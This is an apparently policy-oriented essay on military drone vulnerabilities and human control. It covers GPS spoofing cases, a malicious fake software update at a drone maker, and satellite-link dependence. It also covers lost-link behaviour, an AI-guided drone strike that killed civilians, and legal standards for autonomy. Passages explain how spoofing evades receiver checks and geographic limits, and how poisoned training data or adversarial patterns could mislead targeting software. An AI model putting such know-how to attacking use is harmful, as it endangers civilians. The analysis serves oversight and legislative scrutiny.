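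There are also technical objections. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) points out that an RQ-170 that has lost its link does not normally land by itself at its home base, so the Iranians would have had no automatic landing to redirect. Some American engineers add that the aircraft navigated mainly with inertial sensors, which track its movements and need no outside signal.

The Iranian version depends on one anonymous man who was working on the captured aircraft for Iran. No published evidence supports the American version either. Neither the CIA, which operated the drone, nor the Pentagon explained how Iran captured it intact, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* notes. The incident is therefore weak evidence that anyone has hijacked a military drone by spoofing, although surveys of drone security often cite it as proof.

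### A test in New Mexico

A test in June 2012 is much better documented. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, described it to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives. With permission from the Department of Homeland Security, his team attacked its own drone at the White Sands Missile Range. The drone was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter of a type that police forces used.

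The drone was hovering at 50 feet when the team began sending false GPS signals from a hilltop about half a mile away. The signals made the flight computer calculate that the drone was rising, so it ordered a dive. A safety pilot took over at about 10 feet and prevented a crash. The navigation receiver's standard check for faulty signals missed the attack because it looks for a signal that is inconsistent with the others, and the false signals were all consistent.

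The drone was a civilian model and used civilian GPS, which had no protection against forgery. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, so the test is weak evidence about whether Iran could have captured the RQ-170. FlightGlobal reported that the operator's command link was valid while the drone was diving, which shows that a working data link is not enough for control. Humphreys said his equipment cost between $1,000 and $2,000. He thought capable states could easily develop such a device, but terrorist groups without advanced training probably could not.

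Spoofing can also defeat limits that people set before launch. A commander might allow a drone to attack only inside a certain area, and the software would compare the drone's calculated position with a map. If that position is false, the software can work as designed and still allow an attack outside the area. A legislature that relies on geographical limits for drones without a link therefore needs to ask how the drone determines its position.

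### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

In May 2026 Lithuania said that Russia was using false navigation signals to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania had counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. The signals came from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Long-range drones flying to targets such as Russian ports and refineries were the most exposed.

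One stray drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone that officials believed to be Ukrainian. The next day, a drone alert closed the airport in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and forced members of parliament to take shelter.

Russia's intention is harder to establish than the interference. Transmitters that protect Russian ports would send some drones off course even if nobody chose where they went, so a Ukrainian drone in Latvia does not by itself show that Russia sent it there. Dyson argues that drones bring the ambiguity of cyberspace into the physical world, because outsiders often cannot tell who is operating them or why. When a drone strays into the Baltic states, even the person who launched it may not know where it is going.

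### A false update from a drone maker

In late October 2026, the German company Quantum Systems discovered intruders in its computer network. The company makes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses and that the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, call Falke. The intruders disguised malware as an update for QBase, the program crews use to plan the Vector's flights, according to a Der Spiegel report summarised in TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*.

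The false update reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers but not the aircraft. Inspectors noticed it because nobody had scheduled an update, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*. The attack still led the Bundeswehr to ground all its Quantum Systems drones for a time, although the intruders may not have intended that.

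The company confirmed the attack on 12 November and said its drones were safe to use (Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms*). Suspicion fell on Russia, which denies such attacks (ETV Bharat's *German Drone Maker Supplying Ukraine Reports Cyberattack*, 2026), but investigators have not publicly named anyone. The details of the false update come from Der Spiegel, not the company's statement.

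Like the unarmed Vector, the armed HX-2 receives software updates from its maker. A digital signature lets a customer check that an update comes from the supplier and that nobody has changed it in transit. It gives much less protection if an intruder is already inside the supplier's network and can get a false update signed. The customer then has to run its own tests, which take time, while an army at war wants new software within days.

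### How defences move the risk

One defence against spoofing is to compare satellite navigation with other sensors. Humphreys recommended self-driving cars as a model because they constantly check GPS against cameras, radar and laser sensors. Motion sensors also help, but small drones usually have cheaper ones than large aircraft, so a false signal can push them further off course before the software detects it. The cheapest weapons, which armies buy in the largest numbers, therefore tend to be the least protected against spoofing.

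Newer drones can navigate by comparing camera images with known landmarks, which requires neither a link nor a satellite signal. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, point out that image recognition has its own weaknesses. A specially designed pattern on a tank can make the software overlook the tank or classify it as a civilian vehicle. Someone who tampers with the training data, the examples from which the software learns, can cause errors that appear only in combat. Wilson and Donnelly also describe a hypothetical attack in which someone alters the settings of a targeting program so that drones strike civilian infrastructure.

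When an army gives a drone more onboard software to resist jamming, the drone depends less on its radio link and more on the computers where the supplier develops and trains that software. An operator can see that a link has failed, but neither the operator nor a member of parliament can tell from a drone's normal behaviour that somebody altered its training data a year earlier.

### Outsiders who can limit a weapon

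Some of the most serious losses of availability in Ukraine occurred without enemy action. On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed along the entire front for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed an internal software failure. Robert Brovdi, the head of Ukraine's drone forces, said that units had flown combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Polskie Radio reported that another commander postponed several missions and that Brovdi called for more varied means of communication.

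People can also interrupt the service on purpose. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that Elon Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage over part of the Kherson region in late September 2022, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Ukraine was conducting a counteroffensive at the time, and its forces were trying to encircle Russian troops near the town of Beryslav. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* identifies the engineer as Nicolls. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

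SpaceX's power to disconnect Starlink terminals helped Ukraine in February 2026, when the company cut off those used by Russia. SpaceX had never officially sold terminals in Russia, but Russian forces had obtained them through other countries and used them on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The drones attacked trains, aircraft and a highway that supplied Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). In *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

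Ukraine had good reason to welcome the block, but Ukrainian voters cannot remove the head of SpaceX, and their parliament cannot summon him. If a parliament pays for drones that use a foreign satellite link, someone else still decides when and where the drones can use it.

Software suppliers can have similar influence. If only the manufacturer can produce updates, it can delay a fix, stop supporting an old model or follow its own government's order to end support. In a war where jamming methods change every few weeks, a drone without updates may soon stop being useful, even if it has no secret "off" switch.

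### What the German government answered

To check software independently, a buyer needs its source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. Suppliers usually deliver a finished program, which the buyer can test but cannot easily search for a backdoor, a hidden way in. Access to the code helps only if the buyer has specialists to examine it and can confirm that the program on the drone was built from it. Even then, the buyer can learn little from the code about what image-recognition software has learned to treat as a tank. To find that out, the buyer needs the trained model, its training data and tests.

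In 2026, members of the German parliament from the opposition party AfD asked the government whether the Bundeswehr requires manufacturers such as Helsing or Rheinmetall to disclose their source code, so that it can rule out hidden functions and backdoors (question 6). In its reply of 1 April, published in the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government said that it relies on national security and technological sovereignty in its work with companies, and that its contracts provide for this in the case of key technologies.

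After this reply, members of parliament still do not know whether the Bundeswehr can read the code of the loitering munitions it is buying, whether those weapons count as a key technology, or who would examine the code again after an update. The contracts may contain strong rights, but parliament cannot tell from the reply.

Question 15 was whether training data for systems from companies such as Helsing and Stark are stored and controlled in Germany, or flow to cloud services of partners outside the EU. The government replied that the data are on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. It did not say who controls the data, and a server in Germany can belong to a foreign company. It also did not say who may copy or change the data, or whether the Bundeswehr could use them to retrain the software if a supplier withdrew.

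Two other replies leave similar gaps. The government said it influences the training of AI software through its contracts, but did not describe any of their terms. When asked how it prevents software updates abroad from turning German drones into fully autonomous weapons, it described its case-by-case decisions on export licences. These decisions depend on the use the government expects before the export, and the reply does not cover updates a company sends afterwards.

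### Secrecy and oversight

Governments have a good reason to keep weaknesses secret. A public list of flaws would help an enemy until the military had fixed every aircraft, and the video encryption upgrade shows how long that can take. When reporters asked about the malware in 2011, officials at the Creech base said they did not generally discuss specific vulnerabilities because that helps attackers improve their methods.

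But the same secrecy lets officials decide how much others learn about official mistakes. The Air Force declassified part of the Creech case only after the press had reported it, saying it wanted the public to know that pilots had never lost control. Wired had reported that senior Air Force officials did not know about the infection until the story appeared. The Air Force contradicted this, according to eWeek's *Air Force Claims Drone Malware Was 'Nuisance' Rather Than Serious Threat*, but outsiders could not check which account was true. In Germany, the defence ministry would not comment on reports that it had withdrawn Quantum Systems drones from service (Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff*).

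The unencrypted drone video is the clearest example of the harm. The military knew about the weakness for more than a decade, and militants found it anyway. If Congress had asked about it earlier, the military might have encrypted the video sooner, but the questions might also have alerted the militants sooner.

A parliamentary committee can examine details behind closed doors if its members have technical staff with security clearance. Much of what elected representatives need is less sensitive. They can ask whether independent specialists test the software, how long repairs take and which outsiders can switch off a service, without asking anyone to describe a flaw. When the German government avoided the question about source code, it neither cited secrecy nor offered a confidential answer. If the Bundeswehr has the right to inspect the code, an attacker would learn very little from the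 government saying so.

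## What drones do when the link is lost

Engineers say a drone has lost its link when commands stop reaching it, whether because of jamming, a satellite failure, a hill between the antennas or a fault on board. The drone's software then carries out a response that people had to choose before takeoff.

| Response | What it risks | Who decides in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Return along a stored route | The drone may meet other aircraft or bad weather, and false navigation signals can lead it astray | The crew, by loading the route |
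| Circle and wait for the link | The battery or fuel runs down, and the enemy has time to shoot | The designer sets the limits; the crew picks the place |
| Land | The enemy may capture the drone, its data and its warhead | The designer, or the crew through a setting |
| Self-destruct | The explosion or falling wreckage can hurt people below | The ministry that asks for this function, and the manufacturer |
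| Abort the attack | The target escapes, and the drone still has to go somewhere with a live warhead | The designer, and the commander through orders |
| Continue to the target | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians come near | The ministry that buys this function, and the commander who allows its use |

A Reaper that loses its link normally flies a stored route, because the air force wants the expensive aircraft back. A loitering munition costs far less and destroys itself when it strikes, so its owner has little reason to bring it home, and a drone that returns with a live warhead can endanger the crew. For cheap drones, continuing to the target is often the most militarily useful response.

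Someone must also choose how long the software waits before it treats the link as lost. If the wait is too short, the drone abandons its mission at every brief interruption. If it is too long, the drone keeps flying with nobody in control, and at 220 kilometres per hour it covers more than 600 metres every ten seconds.

### When the stored plan fails

The US Air Force calls the stored plan an emergency mission. In one Reaper accident that the Air Force investigated, the pilot updated the starting point of this mission before landing and tried to send it to the aircraft. The ground station then lost the aircraft's signal during the final approach because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power. The $10.3 million aircraft crashed, but nobody was hurt.

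Sometimes the emergency mission does not start. In August 2017 a Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link and crashed without attempting the mission, according to C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017*. Another Predator lost its link about a minute after a new crew took over. The crew asked radar stations and a fighter aircraft to look for it along its emergency route, but nobody found it (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*). In a January 2016 crash, a computer fault probably corrupted the stored mission. US Air Force investigators found that the aircraft headed for a wrong waypoint at a wrong altitude and gradually descended into the ground.

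A link can also fail in only one direction. In March 2016 a Predator was receiving commands from its crew but had stopped sending data back. The crew thought the link had failed in both directions and the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. But the throttle in the ground station was at idle, and the aircraft followed that setting until it hit the ground, according to US Air Force investigators.

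A drone can also be in danger when its link returns. In August 2023 a Reaper lost its link as it touched down and automatically took off again to retry the landing. It stalled four seconds after the link came back, then hit the runway. US Air Force investigators blamed both the lost link and the crew, who had not followed the procedure for such a climb or checked the throttle and pitch settings.

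Accident reports cover only flights that went wrong, so they do not show how often emergency missions fail. Most of these aircraft were also Predators, an older model. But the failures matter for armed drones because weapons can be lost with the aircraft. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174* describes a Predator that disappeared in Afghanistan in July 2011 with a Hellfire missile on board.

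### Following a target that a person has marked

If the link fails, terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack on a target that a person has already chosen. The operator marks a vehicle in the video, and software on the drone stores a small image of it. In each new frame, the software searches near the vehicle's last position for the patch that best matches the stored image. It also updates that image, because the vehicle looks larger as the drone gets closer.

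The software then steers to keep the direction to the vehicle constant. If that direction does not change while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, even if both are moving. The drone does all these calculations on board, so it continues its approach in the same way when the link fails.

At the HX-2's top speed, a drone that loses its link one kilometre from the target needs about 16 seconds to reach it. In that time a person can walk about 23 metres, enough to get from a house to a parked vehicle. The operator cannot see this happen or stop the attack.

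The tracker matches patterns in an image and may have no information about what the object is. If smoke or trees hide a vehicle for a moment, the tracker may switch to a similar one beside it. If the link is working, the operator can notice the mistake and mark the right vehicle again.

A drone that searches an area for a class of objects, such as tanks, leaves the operator with much less knowledge.

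| Stage | Terminal guidance on a marked target | Search for a class of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Operator has a report of a target and can cancel | Operator knows the area and the types of object, and can change either or cancel |
| Flight with a link | Operator sees the area and can change the target | Operator may see the area and can cancel if the design allows it |
| Choice of the object | Operator marks it after seeing it and its surroundings | Software selects it, perhaps without the operator ever seeing it |
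| After the link fails | Operator knows the target and the last image, but can change nothing | Operator knows only the area and the types, and can change nothing |
| Time from last human decision to impact | Usually seconds | Minutes, or hours if the drone can wait |

The U.S. Department of Defense makes the same distinction. Its 2023 directive classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive.

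The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to make sure that, if communications were lost, the weapons would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 version omits this explicit rule, so readers have to work it out from the definitions. The practical change may be small, because a drone that could select and attack such targets would still count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

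The 2023 text also requires a weapon to stop an attack or ask an operator for input if it cannot finish the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. Without a link it cannot ask, so it has to stop. If it is still within those limits, the rule allows it to continue. What a weapon may do after losing its link therefore depends mostly on the commander's limits. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so these rules may have changed since.

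The German parliament could not find out how much human control remained over 4,000 AI-guided drones that Germany was funding for Ukraine. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025), the government declined to say whether anyone could break off an attack, or whether the drones could rank several possible targets. It argued that the answers would reveal Ukraine's military capabilities. This is a better reason for secrecy than most, because an enemy who knows that a drone abandons its attack when it loses its link has more reason to jam it. But the government told parliament that the drones were not fully autonomous weapons, and members could not check this without the answers it had withheld.

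### How software mistakes one object for another

Engineers train target-recognition software on many labelled images of objects such as tanks or artillery. During a flight, the software scores each possible match in the camera image and treats the object as a target if the score is above a threshold that people have set. Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack the wrong objects more often.

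Even a small error rate can produce many wrong targets where most vehicles are civilian. Suppose an area contains 2 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 90 percent of tanks but mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If it checks every vehicle, it will on average identify 1.8 tanks correctly and mistake 4 civilian vehicles for tanks. More than two-thirds of the vehicles it labels as tanks would be civilian, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 percent.

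Decoys can fool the software because it relies on appearance. An inflatable tank can have the right shape, and a drone that attacks it wastes its warhead and endangers anyone nearby. Darkness, fog and low sun hide details that the software needs. Soldiers also change how their vehicles look, for example by welding metal cages onto tanks, and software that was not trained on images of such vehicles may miss or misidentify them.

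Even if the software identifies a tank correctly, attacking it may be wrong because civilians have entered the area. A program that only looks for tanks will not stop for a child beside one. The designers would have to train it to recognise people too and decide how many people, how close and with what certainty, should make the drone break off. They would have to decide this in advance for every situation, although a commander is supposed to weigh such things case by case.

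Jaura (2026), in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, writes that software could mistake a wounded fighter for an active threat, or a surrendering person's movements for hostile ones. The article includes no test data for this. Jaura also points out that human soldiers make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between people and software under the same conditions.

### What trials have measured

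Helsing says its HX-2 hit the target almost every time in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Interia's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 zawiodły. Ukraina zgłasza problemy z precyzją i kontrolą lotu* reports 5 hits in 14 attempts at the front in Ukraine, based on a Ukrainian military document that the German newspaper Welt obtained. The document attributed the misses to unstable video, limited automatic target detection and clumsy touchscreen controls.

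Helsing is partly right to object to the small number of flights. If the attempts were independent, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. But that range excludes a rate near 100 percent in those conditions, so the company's trials did not predict how the drone would perform at the front at that time.

Bloomberg separately reported that only a quarter of the drones launched successfully, which Helsing denies. Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie* reports that Bloomberg's sources also said the drones lacked some of the planned AI guidance tools. The Ukrainian results are therefore a poor measure of the finished software.

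The HX-2 passed German live-fire trials in November 2026, a step towards first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year, according to Höller. Passing does not by itself show how often a drone hits its target, and Germany's firm orders so far cover only qualification (Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026)).

None of these figures shows how often the software selects the wrong object. A drone that misses a tank and lands in a field counts as a failure, as does one that hits a school bus. To judge the danger to civilians, a parliament needs separate figures for misses and for hits on the wrong object, from trials run with the link switched off and with civilian vehicles, decoys and people in the area.

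### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing model, flew towards Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio signals from the group, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Human operators had sent one of the drones towards a particular petrol station, and its onboard software then chose the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks.

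The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, a student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Early Ukrainian reports also counted nine people injured, according to Outlook India.

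Ukrainian specialists found Molniya drones with a camera but no antenna for an operator's commands. The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and said it does not sell the product in Russia. The data was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images that the drones used for navigation and the code that listed the objects they had been trained to attack.

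It is less clear how much of this evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and that the article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Ukrainian officials said they had examined the computer from the drone that struck the city. Tom's Hardware likewise reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack, while The Insider mentions only modules from other drones.

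The missing antenna shows that no operator was steering the drone by radio, but not that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the drone could have followed a programmed route to a fixed point. The case for autonomy therefore depends mainly on the code, which shows what the software could recognise. No published flight record shows what the software selected in the last seconds before the drone hit the wall.

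Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Russia has not confirmed the findings. Russia was most likely testing drones that can select their own targets, and the fatal drone was probably one of them.

On this account, the three people died because the drone flew into a building on its way to a petrol station that people had chosen as the target, not because the software mistook them for one. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. An operator with live video might have steered around the building or broken off the attack, but this drone had no link to an operator.

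Ukraine had found a similar Molniya before the strike. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence adviser, called it a bad sign and said both countries were in the early stages of testing such systems in combat. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that his country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

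Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles (390 kilometres) of anti-drone netting. People there have also put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. This may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise its target will still come down and may hit something else.

### Does jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

Many officers and companies argue that jamming forces armies to let drones select their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly do this when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target.

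Jamming is a real problem because a drone flies away from its operator and often towards the enemy's jammer. If it is 20 kilometres from the operator and one kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the jamming signal reaches it about 400 times as strongly as the operator's, since radio power falls with the square of the distance. Radios that change frequency rapidly and antennas that favour signals from one direction can make up for part of this difference, but a strong enough jammer close to the target will still cut the link.

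For many targets, however, an army can keep a person in control by using optical fibre or relay aircraft. Fibre is long enough for most of the fighting near the front, and relay aircraft can carry the signal further, as they did for Russia's drones over Kyiv. Fibre can break and relays are vulnerable, so neither works every time.

A person can choose a fixed target, such as a bridge or an ammunition depot, from photographs before launch and give the drone the target's position and image. If the link is then lost, the drone has to find that particular object rather than anything that looks like it, so software does not choose what to hit. Passers-by are still in danger, because nobody can call off the attack after the link fails.

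Terminal guidance can be used against many moving targets near the front if the operator can mark the target before the jamming becomes too strong. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones work similarly against incoming attack drones. According to Outlook India, the operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor can then guide itself.

The case for autonomous targeting as a response to jamming is therefore strongest when the target moves, lies beyond the reach of a reliable link and has no known position at launch, as with a mobile missile launcher far behind the front. The case was weaker for the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which stood still in a city within range of fibre-optic drones.

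Russia probably had other reasons to test its software there. A drone without a radio link is practically invisible to most of Ukraine's detectors, as Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* explains. A fibre-optic drone doesn't emit radio signals either, but it needs a pilot throughout the flight. Software would let a few people launch a whole group at once.

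Governments also give reasons for autonomy that are unrelated to jamming. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A British official told the Financial Times that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". These arguments would still apply if nobody could jam the link, so when a ministry requests an autonomous function, parliament should ask which argument it is relying on.

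An army can also forbid attacks that nobody can call off. Some targets will then escape and may later kill its soldiers or civilians. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid ordinary artillery, since nobody can recall a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place that a person chose, while a drone that searches for half an hour can strike something that arrived after the launch.

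A narrower rule would allow a drone to finish an attack on a target a person has marked, within a short time and a small area, and require it to abort in every other case. The army would keep most of terminal guidance's protection against jamming. It would give up attacking distant moving targets that only an autonomous search could find, unless elected institutions had decided before launch that those targets were worth the risk.

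## What human control requires and whether operators exercise it

Legislators need to know how much control a person should have over an attack before they can decide what a drone may do without a communications link. Governments and campaigners use several standards, and the same flight can meet one and breach another.

### Three standards

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* lists the conditions that the researchers Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later attached to it. They said the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, users should have accurate information and be able to intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. It remains unclear how predictable a weapon has to be, or whether a right of veto is enough.

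The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to the British Parliament, calls this standard ambiguous and possibly elastic. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, so the standard does not require anyone to stay in contact with the weapon.

Since 2022, Britain has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, the policy allows people to exercise this control by setting the system's operating parameters.

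| Standard | Before launch | During flight | At impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators understand the weapon and have accurate information about the target | A person can intervene in time | The attack follows from a human decision, and someone answers for it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | A commander sets limits, such as a time and an area | The weapon stops or asks for input if it cannot keep to the limits; no general duty to keep a link | The result matches what the commander intended |
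| Context-appropriate human involvement (Britain) | A person may set the operating parameters | Depends on the context | People remain responsible; nobody has to approve each strike in every context |

A drone that lost its link and then searched for tanks for half an hour would not be under meaningful human control by most interpretations, because nobody could intervene. It could meet the American standard if senior officials had approved the weapon and a commander had set limits. Whether it met the British standard would depend on what the defence ministry considered appropriate in that context.

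The British wording also weakens a promise Britain has made to other states. In 2024 Britain told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined them as weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. A drone that chose its own targets would fall outside this definition as long as the ministry judged the human involvement appropriate.

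### Reasons and responsibility

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account of meaningful human control with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. Tracing means that others can trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects and is morally responsible for them.

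Suppose a commander wants to destroy a tank but would hold fire if children were next to it. While the link to the drone works, an operator watching the video can act on both the reason to attack and the reason to hold fire. Once the link fails, software that only follows the tank's image would continue the attack even if children were there. This would hardly matter in an empty desert, where there would be no children.

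Tracing can fail even when everybody does their job. An engineer may know how often the software mistakes tractors for tanks but not where an army will use the drone. The operator knows the area is full of farms but may never have seen the error rate. Unless someone has both pieces of information, nobody understands what the drone is likely to do there.

On this account, a person in the loop can still lack control, for example if they have no means of checking the targets they approve, and a system can be under control while nobody is watching it. The account does not specify which reasons a weapon must respond to or how reliably, so a legislature would have to decide both.

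### The Bundestag opinion

In November 2026 the German parliament's research service examined the loitering munitions that the Bundeswehr is buying from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall. Ismar reported on its unpublished opinion in the Süddeutsche Zeitung article *Bundestagsgutachten sieht Bedenken bei „Kamikazedrohnen“*. According to the opinion, autonomous weapons pose "a particular challenge" to the requirement of human control when they operate without a continuous data link or lose it.

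Launching the weapon and defining its target do not amount to sufficient control, according to a summary by the news site Presse Augsburg. Berliner Zeitung adds that it also matters whether a soldier can still intervene, for instance when civilians suddenly enter the danger area. If nobody can, the service considers using such weapons compatible with the law of war only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote desert areas or on the high seas.

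The research service advises members of parliament, and its opinions do not bind the government or the courts. The text is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how the service derives the requirement of human control, which no treaty states in those words.

The nearest treaty rule, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, says that attackers must take all feasible precautions and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. Lawyers can read this duty as covering only what attackers can see and do at the time, in which case an army does not break the law when it cannot recall a weapon. A stricter reading also forbids an army to give up its ability to cancel an attack when civilians are likely to be nearby, and the opinion, as reported, is closer to this reading.

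Natali Gbele, an international lawyer at the University of Munich, also argues that choosing a target is not enough. She says the law requires military discretion in every situation of an attack, and much can change before the drone arrives (Head Topics' *Kamikazedrohnen*, carrying a report by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk).

### Germany's three classes

The German government distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. According to its April 2026 reply in the Bundestag document, it rejects only the fully autonomous weapons and supports an international ban on them. It also wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

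The reply does not make clear whether a loitering munition still counts as under human control after it loses its link. A soldier has launched it under orders, but nobody can influence it any more. The government could count it as controlled because people set its task, while the research service would ask whether they can still intervene.

Defence ministry guidelines from May 2026 suggest that the government interprets human control more broadly. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), they require human control within a responsible chain of command, and one condition is that people can set and validate the rules of engagement. People can meet that condition entirely before launch.

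According to Berliner Zeitung, on 16 November the Bundestag published the government's view that an attack must end immediately if an enemy soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. This statement is harder to reconcile with attacks that nobody can stop, because a drone without a link to its operator can obey the rule only if its software recognises surrender and such injuries. Otherwise, commanders would have to keep it away from situations in which either is likely.

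Nicole Gohlke, a member of parliament for the opposition Left party, asked the defence minister to disclose whether real human control "until impact" is possible with the three companies' weapons. The ministry told Bayerischer Rundfunk that the Bundeswehr does not use fully autonomous weapons and that people remain in command of its AI weapons. Control "until impact" is too strict a standard if taken literally, because the delay in a satellite link can prevent an operator from stopping an attack in the last second or two. It would be more useful to know how many seconds or minutes may pass between the last possible intervention and impact.

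### Are drones like missiles?

Supporters of greater autonomy point out that armies have long used missiles they cannot recall, and argue that armies may therefore also let a drone finish its attack without a link to its operator. Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that some existing British missiles can "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". The German government says that the same international law applies to drones as to other weapons.

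Flight time alone does not refute this. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes about 33 minutes to cover 500 kilometres, and an HX-2 at top speed takes about 27 minutes to cover its full 100-kilometre range. Civilians therefore have at least as much time to walk into the missile's path as into the drone's.

What people know about the place of impact matters more. Before firing a cruise missile at an ammunition depot, planners can study who works there, choose a time when few people are around and estimate how far the blast will reach. They can do the same for a drone attack on a fixed target. But if a drone searches an area for any tank, it may strike somewhere nobody has examined.

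The comparison with a missile works well for a drone that loses its link seconds after an operator has marked a vehicle, but poorly for a drone on a long search, unless the missile also searches. Some anti-ship missiles switch on a radar near the end of their flight and look for a ship. Air-defence weapons can select incoming missiles by themselves. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, writes in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* that such autonomy is neither new nor wrong in itself, and that armies have long needed it to stop incoming munitions.

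But these weapons mostly operate at sea or against objects in the air, where there are usually fewer civilians than on a road or in a village. The research service's exception for the high seas follows the same logic. Existing missiles are therefore better evidence for its distinction between settings than for a general permission for drones.

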